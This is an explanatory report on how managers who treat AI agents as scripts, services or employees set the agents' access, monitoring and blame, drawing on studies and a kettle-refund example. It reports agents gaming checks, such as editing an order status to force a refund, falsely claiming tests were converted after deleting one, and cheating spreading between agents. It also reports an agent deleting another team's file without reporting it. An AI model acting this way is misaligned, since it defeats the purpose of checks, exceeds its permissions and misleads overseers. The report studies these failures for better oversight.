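# How treating AI agents as simple automation affects organizational oversight

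## What separates an AI agent from simple automation

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose its own steps and tools for reaching a goal it is given. Simple automation is software that carries out steps a person fixed in advance. Examples include scripts, spreadsheet macros, and the bots of robotic process automation (RPA), which click through office software as a clerk would. Companies have run simple automation for decades and have habits for deciding what access to give it, how often to check it, and whom to call when it breaks. Many now put agents into the same jobs and may manage them the same way. A manager who thinks of an agent as one more script may give it too much access, watch it too little, and blame the wrong thing when it does harm.

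### A refund script and a refund agent

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances online has for years used a script to handle refunds by a single rule: if the order is returned, pay the listed price. It then replaces the script with an agent instructed to "resolve customer complaints". The agent can read messages, edit order records, write to customers, and trigger payments through the old refund rule, which the company kept as one of the agent's tools.

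A customer asks for a refund on a kettle they threw away because it arrived with a cracked base and leaked all over the worktop. They paid 40 euros in a sale, and the listed price is now 55.

The script does nothing with this. The order's status is "delivered", so the condition fails and the script never sends any money. Eventually the customer phones and a person sorts it out. That's poor service, but anyone who had read the rule could have predicted it.

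The agent's actions are harder to predict. It might ask for a photograph, offer a new kettle, or pass the case to an employee. It might also try the refund tool, get a refusal because the order's status isn't "returned", change the status to "returned", and try again. This time the refund goes through at 55 euros, which is 15 euros too much. The customer is happy and the complaint disappears from the queue, but the warehouse records now list a kettle that is in a landfill.

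*Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes "workflows" from "agents", as many developers do. In a workflow, the model and its tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. The guide lists issuing refunds among the things a customer-support agent can do. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. Using an agent therefore involves some unpredictability, since a company that could write down every step of handling a complaint would have little need for one.

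### Four expectations that hold for a script

People who work with scripts learn to expect four things of them:

1. A script takes only the steps someone wrote for it.
2. It behaves the same way each time.
3. It stops or shows an error when it fails.
4. It does not find new means to its goal.

These hold for the refund script, more or less, and every one of them can fail for the agent.

When the agent asks the customer for a photograph, it takes a step nobody wrote. That step is harmless and probably what the company hoped for. But because the agent can add steps like this, nobody can list what it will do by reading its instruction, which makes it hard to decide what access to give it. Under the security rule of least privilege, an account gets only the access its task needs. The script needs only to read the order status and send a payment. For agents, listing the required actions is an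 open problem. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

An agent can be less consistent than a script even when both have the same average success rate. Suppose each handles 90% of complaints correctly. The script always handles ordinary complaints correctly and always fails on odd ones, while the agent may have a 90% chance of success on any given complaint. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, uses a measure called pass^k that distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. With k = 10, the script still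 scores 90%, but the agent scores 0.9^10, or about 35%, if its runs are independent. A manager can therefore learn a lot from one successful test about how the script will handle that complaint next time, but much less about how the agent will.

That study examines three possible sources of the variation: randomness in the model's output and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. For example, "Resolve customer complaints" is ambiguous because a resolved complaint could mean a closed ticket, a satisfied customer or a correct payment. An agent may also reach the same result through different steps, so an auditor who has reviewed one refund from start to finish can't assume the agent handles other refunds the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of outcome, path and cost separately, partly because varying sequences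 of actions make compliance audits harder.

The third expectation, about errors, is unreliable even for simple automation. If the customer had returned the kettle, the script would have paid 55 euros for a 40-euro purchase without showing an error. RPA bots are also known to break easily. When a redesigned screen moves a button, the bot may stop or, worse, type into the wrong field and continue. But a script repeats its mistakes, so once someone notices one, they can usually find the rest by searching the records.

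An agent can fail and report success. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the AI research group Transluce, Zhang (2026) looked for this in about 8,600 real sessions of agents that write software. In one session, the agent removed a failing test, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. A language model scored every session and counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. Severe overselling of success occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset (roughly 85 sessions) and in 0.1% of Transluce's own. It is unclear why the two rates differ so much, since models, tasks and users all varied between the collections. A rate of 1.8% is low, but in these cases the user sees a report of success instead of the error message that would usually signal trouble.

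Changing the kettle's status to "returned" breaks the last expectation. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies a check but defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is maximum uptime and which turns off security updates to avoid reboots. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking with 20,111 agents and six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

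Vaid also found that cheating spreads between agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Scripts do not pick up tricks from each other, but if the appliance company runs many refund agents that share notes on past tickets, one agent's trick with the order status could become common practice within days.

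### A difference of degree

Many products called agents choose few or none of their own steps. Anthropic noted that some of its customers use "agent" for fully autonomous systems and others for systems that follow a predefined workflow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, and on a survey of practitioners about 86 more such systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built structured workflows, in which people define the sequence of tasks beforehand. One system, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model has freedom only within each step. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from live systems.

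In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. They found that teams set these limits on purpose, giving up capability to get control. Their data end in November 2025 and skew towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The share of agents with such tight limits may well be lower now.

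Treating an agent as a script is sometimes nearly right. Suppose the appliance company had bought a more limited refund agent that looks up the order, sorts the complaint into one of six types, proposes an amount and waits for a clerk to approve it. This agent couldn't edit order records, so it couldn't use the trick with the status. It might sort the same complaint differently on different days, but otherwise a manager would be mostly right to treat it as a script. Because both products are called "refund agent", though, a manager can't tell from the label which expectations are safe.

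An agent's behavior also depends on the model inside it, and the differences are very large. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its measures is the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent tasked with freeing up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

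Gray Swan designs its benchmarks to measure hazards, so the results don't imply that a refund desk running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on six in ten complaints. The estimates are also rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval that Faisal gives as 1.2% to 7.8%, and small gaps between neighbouring models mean little. Some counts of this kind are probably too low. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) who used an automated monitor to find cheating in their own evaluations treat the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. These caveats do not come close to explaining the nearly eightyfold gap between the best model and the worst.

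Models from the same company can also cheat at very different rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%. If the appliance company switched models but kept the same instruction, tools and permissions, its system could behave quite differently. A manager who thinks of the agent as a script would treat the switch as routine maintenance.

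### From category to harm

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. People usually build this picture from a category they think the system belongs to, such as tool, employee, or autonomous system. Misframing means placing an agent in a category whose usual expectations don't apply to it. A manager who expects an agent to feel responsible for its work, as an employee would, has also misframed it, and so has one who sets up elaborate controls for a five-step workflow that cannot deviate from its sequence.

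Oversight consists of three decisions. The first is about permissions, meaning which accounts, keys and roles the agent holds before it starts work, and which individual actions need a person's approval while it runs. The second is about monitoring, meaning who checks the agent's work, how often, and what they look at. The third is incident attribution, in which the organization identifies what caused a problem and who was responsible, and this determines what it repairs.

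Suppose the manager at the appliance company thinks of the new agent as a better refund script and makes three decisions that would have been sensible for a script. First, the manager gives the agent the old script's service account, a login for a program rather than a person. That account can change any field in the order records, which never mattered because the script used it only to read one field and send a payment. Second, the manager keeps checking the error log once a week, and the log stays empty. Third, when the stock count comes out wrong in the spring, the manager asks the IT department to find the bug. IT finds none, because every component did what its code specifies.

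Laid out as a chain, the claim has four links:

1. A decision-maker places the agent in the category of simple automation.
2. That category supplies expectations, such as the four above.
3. Those expectations shape the decisions about permissions, monitoring and attribution.
4. Those decisions change how much harm the agent does.

What managers call an agent, what they expect of it, how much access they give it and how closely they check it can each change without the others. Managers may call an agent a "tool" and still expect it to surprise them. A manager may also know that the agent is unpredictable but give it an old service account with broad access because setting up a narrower one would delay the launch. Correcting that manager's understanding of the agent would not change its access. People may also check an agent less because it has seemed reliable, a form of complacency that has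 little to do with whether they think of it as automation. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to keep the agent, the task and the workload the same and change only what people believe the agent to be.

The claim that an agent's decisions lead to harm needs separate evidence. Broad access causes damage only when an agent misuses it, and how often that happens depends on the model and on how many of the agent's steps the company has fixed in advance. With a model that almost never cheats, the appliance company might run its refund agent on the old service account for years without losing anything.

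## How decision-makers classify agents and what each category leads them to expect

People who meet something new usually decide what kind of thing it is, and then assume it has the properties of that kind. Someone who knows that robins are birds and that birds lay eggs can infer that robins lay eggs. The psychologist Michelene Chi uses this example in *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008) to explain how a concept "inherits" features from its category. The manager at the appliance company made the same kind of inference after mistaking the refund agent for a script.

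### Why a wrong category is hard to correct

Chi studies why students cling to some wrong ideas about science but easily give up others, such as simple false beliefs. In one study Chi describes, 12 eighth-grade students held 31 stable false beliefs about blood circulation, such as the idea that the heart adds oxygen to blood. After reading a text that contradicted these beliefs, they corrected 71% of them.

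Corrections of this sort help much less when the category is wrong. Chi imagines a child who thinks a whale is a fish and so assumes that it has gills. When told that whales breathe through a blowhole, the child accepts this but now thinks a whale is a fish with a blowhole, and still can't explain why a shark suffocates out of water when a whale doesn't.

Chi's real example comes from Law and Ogborne, who in 1988 had students write their ideas about motion as rules in a programming language. One student assumed that every motion needs something to supply a force. When her program gave the wrong cause for a falling apple, she rewrote her rule about gravity twice and then patched other rules. She was willing to change her mind, but none of her changes addressed the assumption that caused the error.

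People can also fit a correct fact into a mistaken understanding without noticing a conflict. About half the students in Chi's circulation studies thought blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back. A student who believes this can read that the heart pumps blood to the lungs and conclude that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does to the rest of the body.

Similarly, a manager who believes the agent is a script might find an order marked "returned" for a kettle that never came back and conclude that the code has a bug. The manager asks IT to block that status change unless the warehouse has scanned the item. The company should have had this rule from the start, but the manager now thinks of the agent as a script with one more condition. If the agent next closes a complaint by sending a 55-euro voucher, the manager will look for another bug.

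According to Chi, people can move something to a new category only if they realize they have misclassified it and already have the right category. Children can reclassify whales from fish to mammals because they already know about mammals. Physics students struggle with heat because they have no category for processes in which many independent collisions produce a pattern that no single part directs. Managers may have a similar problem with agents. They know software and people, and an agent doesn't behave quite like either. A manager who learns that an agent isn't a script may decide that it is a sort of employee.

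A broad category misleads people less than a specific one that is wrong. Chi gives the example of a museum visitor who sees a gavial, a relative of the crocodile. If the visitor classifies it as an "animal", everything they infer will be roughly right, but if they classify it as a "mammal", much of it will be wrong. By the same logic, calling an agent "software" is safer than calling it a "script".

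How far this applies to managers is uncertain. Chi's evidence comes from students learning science, and unlike them, a manager who loses money on refunds has a financial reason to reconsider. Chi also knew of no research that had tried to correct the categories students use. The theory is hard to test as well, because Chi defines robust misconceptions partly as those that come from a wrong category.

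### When groups in one organization hold different frames

*Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) defines a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand technology in their organization. Colleagues who work closely together tend to develop a shared one. Frames are "congruent" when different groups have similar expectations on the points that matter, even if they don't agree on everything.

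Alpha, a pseudonym for a consulting firm of more than 10,000 people, had bought Lotus Notes, a program for email, shared databases and group discussions. Orlikowski followed its arrival in one office over five months in 1991, with 91 interviews across the firm. The chief information officer had decided within an hour of trying Notes that it was a revolution, and had it installed without pilots and with little training. The consultants compared it to tools they already had. One called it "big email", and another asked whether it was a new version of their spreadsheet program. In those first months they mostly used it for email, and few used it to share expertise, which was why the firm had bought it.

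The two groups also disagreed about security. The chief information officer thought Notes would transform the firm but said that it raised no new issues of security or confidentiality, which shows that a person can call a technology revolutionary and still assume that the old controls are enough. Consultants who thought of Notes as an office tool did worry about who would see client data, whether colleagues might take it to competitors, and whether a court could demand the databases.

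Orlikowski and Gash expected managers, technical staff and users to each hold a different frame. But at Alpha, the managers saw Notes much as the other consultants did. They had played no part in buying it and knew it only as users, and the junior consultants were training to become managers. This suggests that a person's frame depends less on rank than on how they encounter the system. A manager may have seen only the vendor's demonstration of an agent, while an engineer reads the logs and sees the agent editing order records to get past a refusal. The engineer may then assume that the manager has accepted a risk the manager has never heard of.

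Frames were probably only one reason Notes disappointed. The consultants had to account for their hours and got little training, and one manager had worked 600 hours of overtime that year. People that busy might have ignored Notes even if they had understood it well. Orlikowski and Gash see frames as a complement to such explanations. They also warn that early interpretations become built into routines and are then hard to change.

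### What people call agents in surveys

The most direct survey evidence suggests that most leaders do not say they see agents as simple automation. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, draws on responses collected in spring 2025 from 2,102 people in 116 countries and more than 21 industries. Of these respondents, 76% said they view agentic AI as "more like a coworker than a tool". At most a quarter lean towards "tool", and some of them may have had in mind a tool much less predictable than a script.

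We probably cannot conclude much more from the figure. Ransbotham and colleagues do not print the exact question or the answer options. If respondents had to choose between the two words, those who thought neither fitted still had to pick one. Only 35% of organizations had adopted agentic AI, so many respondents were probably describing something they had never managed.

It is also unclear how many respondents were leaders. BCG (2025), which sponsored the research and sells advice on adopting AI, calls all 2,102 of them "executives" in its press release. *Artificial Intelligence in Business Gets Real* (Ransbotham, 2020) describes the sample for the 2018 survey in the same series as executives, managers and analysts, drawn partly from the magazine's readers. If the researchers recruited the same way in 2025, that year's sample leans towards people who already like reading about AI and management.

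Other answers in the 2025 survey suggest that "coworker" reflects respondents' impression of AI more than its actual role. Only 11% said that AI currently acts as a colleague in their organization, while 26% said it acts as an assistant, and 10% agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority. These answers don't contradict the 76%, because the questions covered AI in general. Before agents were common, 60% of employees in BCG (2022) already saw AI as "a coworker and not a job threat". That question contrasted a coworker with a threat rather than a tool, so comparing the 60% with the 76% can't show a trend. Both results do suggest that people readily accept the word "coworker" when they feel friendly towards a technology.

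Chi's group had a better way to find out what people believe. They inferred a student's mental model from a set of answers, used it to predict the student's answers to new questions, and then asked those questions. A survey of managers could do the same by describing the kettle complaint and asking what the agent will do when the refund tool rejects the request. A manager who answers "stop and show an error" is thinking of the agent as a script, whatever they call it.

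Other recent surveys compare how much executives and their staff expect of AI, without asking what kind of thing an agent is:

- Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to do what the headline says.
- In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 18% of executives said that AI acts with high autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents. Seventy percent of all respondents said that the AI can act only with human approval.
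- Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* covers a 2025 survey of 1,000 security professionals, in which 71% of executives and 22% of analysts saw productivity gains from AI.

In all three, executives credit AI with more than their staff do. This fits poorly with the idea that leaders dismiss agents as simple macros, though it doesn't quite rule it out. An executive might trust AI over their own judgement because they expect it to be as dependable as a calculator.

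### Five categories and what they imply

Decision-makers can put agents in categories other than "tool" and "coworker". In *The Right Mental Model For Agentic AI*, the research and advisory firm Forrester asks whether an agent is an employee, an enterprise application, an RPA bot or a callable service, meaning a program that other software sends requests to. Another option is "autonomous system", the category people use for driverless vehicles. The table shows what a manager would normally do under each category. Its "script" category includes RPA bots.

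| Category | Access | Checking | Blame after harm | Where it fits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Reuse the account the job already has | Test once, then watch for errors | A bug, or whoever last changed the code | Workflows with fixed steps | The agent can add steps, or fail and report success |
| Application | Set roles at installation | Test each release and audit the logs | The vendor, or the IT team that configured it | Tracking versions, suppliers and owners | A passed test says less about the next run |
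| Service | Allow one defined type of request | Monitor uptime and the format of replies | The provider, or the team that sent the request | Agents that only return an answer | A well-formed reply can hide a harmful action |
| Employee | Give it a named identity and widen access with trust | Review its work and rely on it to raise problems | The agent and its supervisor | Giving each agent an identity and a responsible manager | An agent can't bear responsibility, and its own reports may be false |
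| Autonomous system | Set narrow limits and a way to stop it | Monitor it continuously | Whoever deployed it and set its limits | Agents that choose many steps on live systems | Wasteful for a five-step workflow, and "it acted on its own" can become an excuse |

A manager's response to the kettle refund depends on how they classify the agent. A manager who thinks of it as a service sees a properly formatted "complaint resolved" reply and doesn't look further. One who thinks of it as an employee might write a longer instruction forbidding it to alter records to get a refund through. Ransbotham and colleagues similarly write that a tool's malfunction is a defect, while a coworker's mistake is an occasion for management and learning. Only a manager who thinks of the agent as an autonomous system is likely to start by asking why it could edit that field at all.

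Advisers disagree most about classifying agents as "employees". Ransbotham and colleagues recommend an "HR for agents" function to onboard, evaluate, retrain and retire them. One of their interviewees, an investor at Citi Ventures, wants companies to train, coach and supervise agents like coworkers. Forrester accepts that the idea helps with setting up an agent's identity and permissions. But it argues that the word also implies judgement and accountability that agents don't have, so companies manage agents one by one and neglect controls on the whole system. The two sides disagree about how the label affects what managers do, but neither offers evidence on that.

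Forrester would rather companies think of an agent as both a "skill", a clearly bounded ability, and a "product" with an owner, monitoring and a maintenance plan. This works well for its example of an agent that summarizes case law, but less well for the refund agent, because no one has yet defined the limits of that agent's abilities.

### The case against "tool"

Some practitioners object to calling agents "tools". *What changed* (2026) is a position paper from a working group of the MACH Alliance, an industry association whose members sell and install business software. The group argues that people expect a tool to be predictable and fully under human control, so they don't ask who is responsible for an agent's decisions, what limits its authority, or what would count as a mistake.

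The working group makes a similar criticism of two other categories. People who think of an agent as a search engine check whether its answers are accurate but forget that it can also act. People who think of it as traditional software treat every deviation as a bug, so they may miss real failures and mistake acceptable behavior for failure. If the refund agent offers the customer a new kettle when the manager expected a refund, it has deviated from the plan but may have made the best available choice.

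The MACH Alliance offers no data on what people who call agents "tools" do or fail to ask, and its members would benefit if companies decided that agents need new systems and governance. Its view of tools is also narrow. People don't leave a chainsaw running unattended or blame it for an accident. A manager who thought of an agent that way might be more careful with it than one who called it a colleague, because it would be clear that a person is responsible for every refund. The Alliance's point about traditional software is stronger, since agents do vary from one run to the next.

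The working group also warns against treating agents like human employees. It says that applying existing rules for either automation or employees can restrict an agent so much that it is useless, or give the company false confidence.

### What people say and what procedures do

A company's procedures can put an agent in a different category from the one its managers would choose. Suppose a manager introduces a refund agent to staff as "our new digital colleague" but requests its login on the form the company uses for scripts. The form will affect what the agent can access more than the manager's description will.

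Security departments group agents with scripts for some purposes. Security Magazine quotes the chief information security officer of Keeper Security, which sells password and access software, listing automation scripts, service accounts and AI agents together as "non-human identities". This is a reasonable way to count logins that belong to no person, and it becomes misframing only if an organization assumes that everything on the list behaves alike. In a survey the magazine reports, 65% of organizations had all their AI identities in a formal system of registration and authorization, and 6% did not track them at all.

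Many organizations have no procedure designed for agents. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* found that barely half had a strategy for managing AI. According to Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, 91% learn what an agent did only afterward, and 31% rely mainly on employees following written policies. Okta sells identity software, and the second report carries the brand of Netskope, a security vendor, so both companies benefit when customers worry about these gaps.

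Even if these numbers are right, they don't show what anyone believes about agents. A company might check work afterwards because it considers a script reliable, because it trusts an employee, or because nobody has had time to set up anything better.

Procedures can also be stricter than the label suggests. Pan and colleagues, for example, found structured workflows. An executive at Chevron told Ransbotham and colleagues that a person there always reviews the output. Truist Bank's former head of generative AI said the bank supervised some systems closely and let others run without a person, depending on the risk.

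The 76% figure is therefore consistent with a narrower version of the claim, that people may call agents coworkers while their organizations manage them like scripts. Testing this would require a study that records both the language and the management practices in the same companies. Ransbotham and colleagues asked mainly about attitudes and plans. For example, 58% of respondents whose organizations already used agentic AI extensively expected it to change their governance structure within three years.

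## Experiments on whether the label changes oversight

An experiment can test whether a label changes how people oversee AI by keeping the work identical and changing only the description of who did it. A survey can't isolate the label's effect, because companies that call their agents "coworkers" may also have different agents, doing different work, under different managers.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way an AI was described affected how well managers caught deliberate errors in documents. Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and the other three researchers work at BCG's research institute. On average, the description made no detectable difference. In a minority of firms, though, managers caught fewer errors when they believed an AI "employee" had written the documents than when they believed they had used an AI "tool".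 If thinking of AI as ordinary software made people careless, they should have caught fewer errors with the "tool".

The detailed results come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. They published a new version in July, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same main findings from it: the label barely affected most managers, but error detection was about 16% worse in the minority.

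### Agents on organizational charts

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) or finance at private companies, about 85% of them in the United States. Of these, 31% said their organization's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on their organizational charts.

The second figure may overstate how many companies treat agents as staff. The question covered workflow charts as well as organizational charts, and it defined agents as "software or tools that take on tasks or roles". A manager could truthfully answer yes if the invoicing software appears in a diagram of the invoice process. Other companies clearly mean more than that. An executive at a logistics company said it gives one agent a job description and performance targets and treats it as a peer of the people on its team.

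Some managers said that their leaders present AI as both a tool and a teammate. Among managers whose firms had agents on a chart, 51% chose "teammate" and 76% chose "tool", so at least 27% chose both. At other firms the figures were 24% and 56%. The survey by Ransbotham and colleagues may have made people choose between the two words, which would hide this overlap. Managers at firms with agents on a chart were also twice as likely to say that their organization discourages the use of AI (18% against 9%). Large companies are more common in this group, and they may send their managers mixed messages. Some respondents may also tick a lot of boxes.

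### One set of documents, three authors

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the managers to review five documents in 20 minutes. Finance managers got budget documents and HR managers got job descriptions. Of the 1,261, 857 took part, and the researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager read one of three descriptions, chosen at random:

- **AI tool:** the manager had drafted the documents with a generative AI tool that they had recently started using.
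- **AI employee:** an AI system named ALEX-3 had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organizational chart.
- **Human employee:** a person named Alex had drafted them, also a direct report of six months' standing with a place on the chart.

These descriptions differ in more than the category. The tool is new, while ALEX-3 has apparently been doing the job for half a year, and a manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely for that reason alone. The manager also produced the drafts in the first version but only received them in the other two. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of several things that tend to come with the word "employee", and it can't show which of them matters.

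To score the reviews, the researchers used a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. Suppose a budget contains 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, of which 8 are real errors. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/20, or 0.40. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

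F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50

A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but low precision, which would lower the F1 score. The managers in the experiment did about as well as this hypothetical manager. Those with the "tool" description averaged an F1 of 0.48 and a recall of 0.41, so they missed more than half of the errors.

### No detectable difference on average

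Across all managers, the "AI employee" description lowered F1 by 0.004 compared with the "tool" description. Based on the standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so the label might change average accuracy by a few points in either direction, but a large effect is unlikely. Managers who thought a human had written the documents also did no better or worse than those given the "tool" description.

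The null result may be partly due to managers forgetting or ignoring the description. When the researchers asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 24% of the "tool" group answered incorrectly, compared with about 11% of the "AI employee" group. A label that people don't remember probably has little influence on them. But managers in real companies also forget what an agent was called when it was introduced, so the result may still apply to them.

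Many accounts of the experiment omit the average result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and O’Donnell's MIT Technology Review article *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) both report that managers found 18% fewer errors, as though the figure held for managers in general. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, does report that the stated source generally made little difference.

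### Where firms already list agents

The effect appears among managers who said in the survey that their firm puts agents on a chart. The table compares these managers with the whole sample. "Change" is the difference in results between the "AI employee" and "tool" descriptions, in percentage points except for F1.

| Outcome | All managers: "tool" | All managers: change | Agents on chart: "tool" | Agents on chart: change |
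|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 46% | +3 | 50% | +22 |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 | 51% | −9 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 | 19% | +8 |

The 16% that HCAMag reports is a drop of 0.07 from 0.44. The 18% in other accounts probably refers to recall, which fell by about 7 points from 37%. Precision fell too, so these managers missed more errors and a larger share of the passages they flagged were fine. Being more selective about what to flag would not explain both changes.

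For the second row, the researchers first asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too. Almost all said yes, because they had nothing to lose by asking. The researchers then asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a second review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. With the "AI employee" description, requests in the subgroup rose from 50% to 72%.

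Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described these requests for a second review as "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. That is one possible reading, but most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers' decisions matched their performance, with managers asking for a second review after doing badly and declining one after doing well. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" description raised this match by about 17 percentage points, even though these managers checked less well.

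The experiment had no second reviewer, so it doesn't show whether a company would end up with more errors. If the second reviewer is careful, the company might end up with fewer, but the review would take up that person's time. If the second reviewer also assumes that ALEX-3's work is someone else's responsibility, the errors remain.

The accountability figures come from a question in which managers divided 100 points among themselves, their team, their leaders, the AI system and anyone else. Even the subgroup given the "AI employee" description assigned about 42 points to themselves and 27 to the AI. They shifted some of the blame to ALEX-3 but didn't consider it mainly responsible.

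### How firm the subgroup result is

If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each description. The accuracy results cover even fewer people, because 100 of the 813 managers did not submit their reviewed documents.

The draft's charts show 90% confidence intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so exclude zero more easily. The result for second reviews is still statistically significant at the 5% level, though only narrowly. The effect of the description on F1 differed by 0.084 between managers at firms with agents on a chart and managers at other firms, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.16. The corresponding differences in accountability are significant only at the 10% level.

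It would help to know whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup, because about one in twenty subgroup tests will show a "significant" effect by chance when there is no real effect. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), is dated January 6, three days before the experiment began. It lists the three descriptions and several outcomes, including error detection and requests for further review, but doesn't mention organizational charts. The full analysis plan is not public. The draft describes its outcomes as preregistered but doesn't claim this for the subgroup.

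Several things support the result. Managers answered the question about charts before they saw any description, so the description can't have affected who was in the subgroup. The researchers also had a reason to expect a difference there, since ALEX-3 resembles a colleague to managers whose companies have AI employees but is only a character in an exercise to other managers. The researchers ran similar comparisons by daily AI use, technology industry and company size, and none showed the same pattern. I would still want a replication before relying on the result, preferably one that recruits enough managers from firms with agents on their charts.

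### The comparison with a human employee

The results for the group who read about the human Alex suggest that the word "employee" alone apparently isn't enough to make managers relax. In the subgroup, managers scored about 0.05 higher on F1 with the human description than with the "tool" description, and 0.07 lower with ALEX-3. They were also less likely to ask for a second review of the human's work. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as something between a tool and a person, which nobody feels fully responsible for checking.

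This check uses the same statistical model as the main result with a different group as the baseline, and the key estimates are identical in both tables, so it adds less than the draft suggests by presenting it as separate. The model also assumes that working at a firm with agents on a chart has the same effect on managers in the "tool" group as on those in the human group. The 0.07 drop therefore depends partly on how well managers did with the human Alex. If the groups are of equal size, the published coefficients imply that a comparison of only the "tool" and "AI employee" groups would give a drop of roughly 0.05 or 0.06, with an interval that probably includes zero. The increase in requests for a second review would hold up better.

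### Why an AI employee might get less checking

Wiles's explanation is that the label changes whom people hold responsible. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, Wiles told HCAMag, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass gives a real case from the researchers' interviews. One manager's organization has an agent named Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

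Wiles also suggests that managers assume their organization wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. This explanation concerns how reliable the agent seems rather than whose job it is to check its work, so it would call for a different remedy. If managers don't feel responsible, the company could name a person who answers for each agent's work, as Wiles recommends. If they overestimate the agent, showing them its error rate would make more sense.

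The experiment gives little support to either explanation. If managers had thought ALEX-3 was especially reliable, they should have felt more confident signing off on its documents, but their confidence didn't detectably change. Managers at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees assigned about 6 points more responsibility to the AI system when they read the "AI employee" description, but their accuracy stayed the same. People can evidently shift some responsibility onto an AI and still check its work as carefully as before.

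*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), by contrast, warns that simply pairing an employee with AI can make that employee seem like the main person responsible, even when this is unwarranted. This may be compatible with the finding by Wiles and colleagues, who asked managers about their own responsibility. People may excuse themselves for an AI's mistake but blame a colleague for the same one.

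Some publicity also attributes findings about morale to the experiment. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that humanizing AI erodes trust and professional identity, and Kropp told Rogelberg that the "AI employee" group worried more about losing their jobs. In the March draft, the experiment shows no effect on job worries. The links with job worries, trust and identity come from the survey, in which managers reported more concern if their leaders presented AI as a teammate. Those leaders may differ in other ways, such as talking more about cutting staff.

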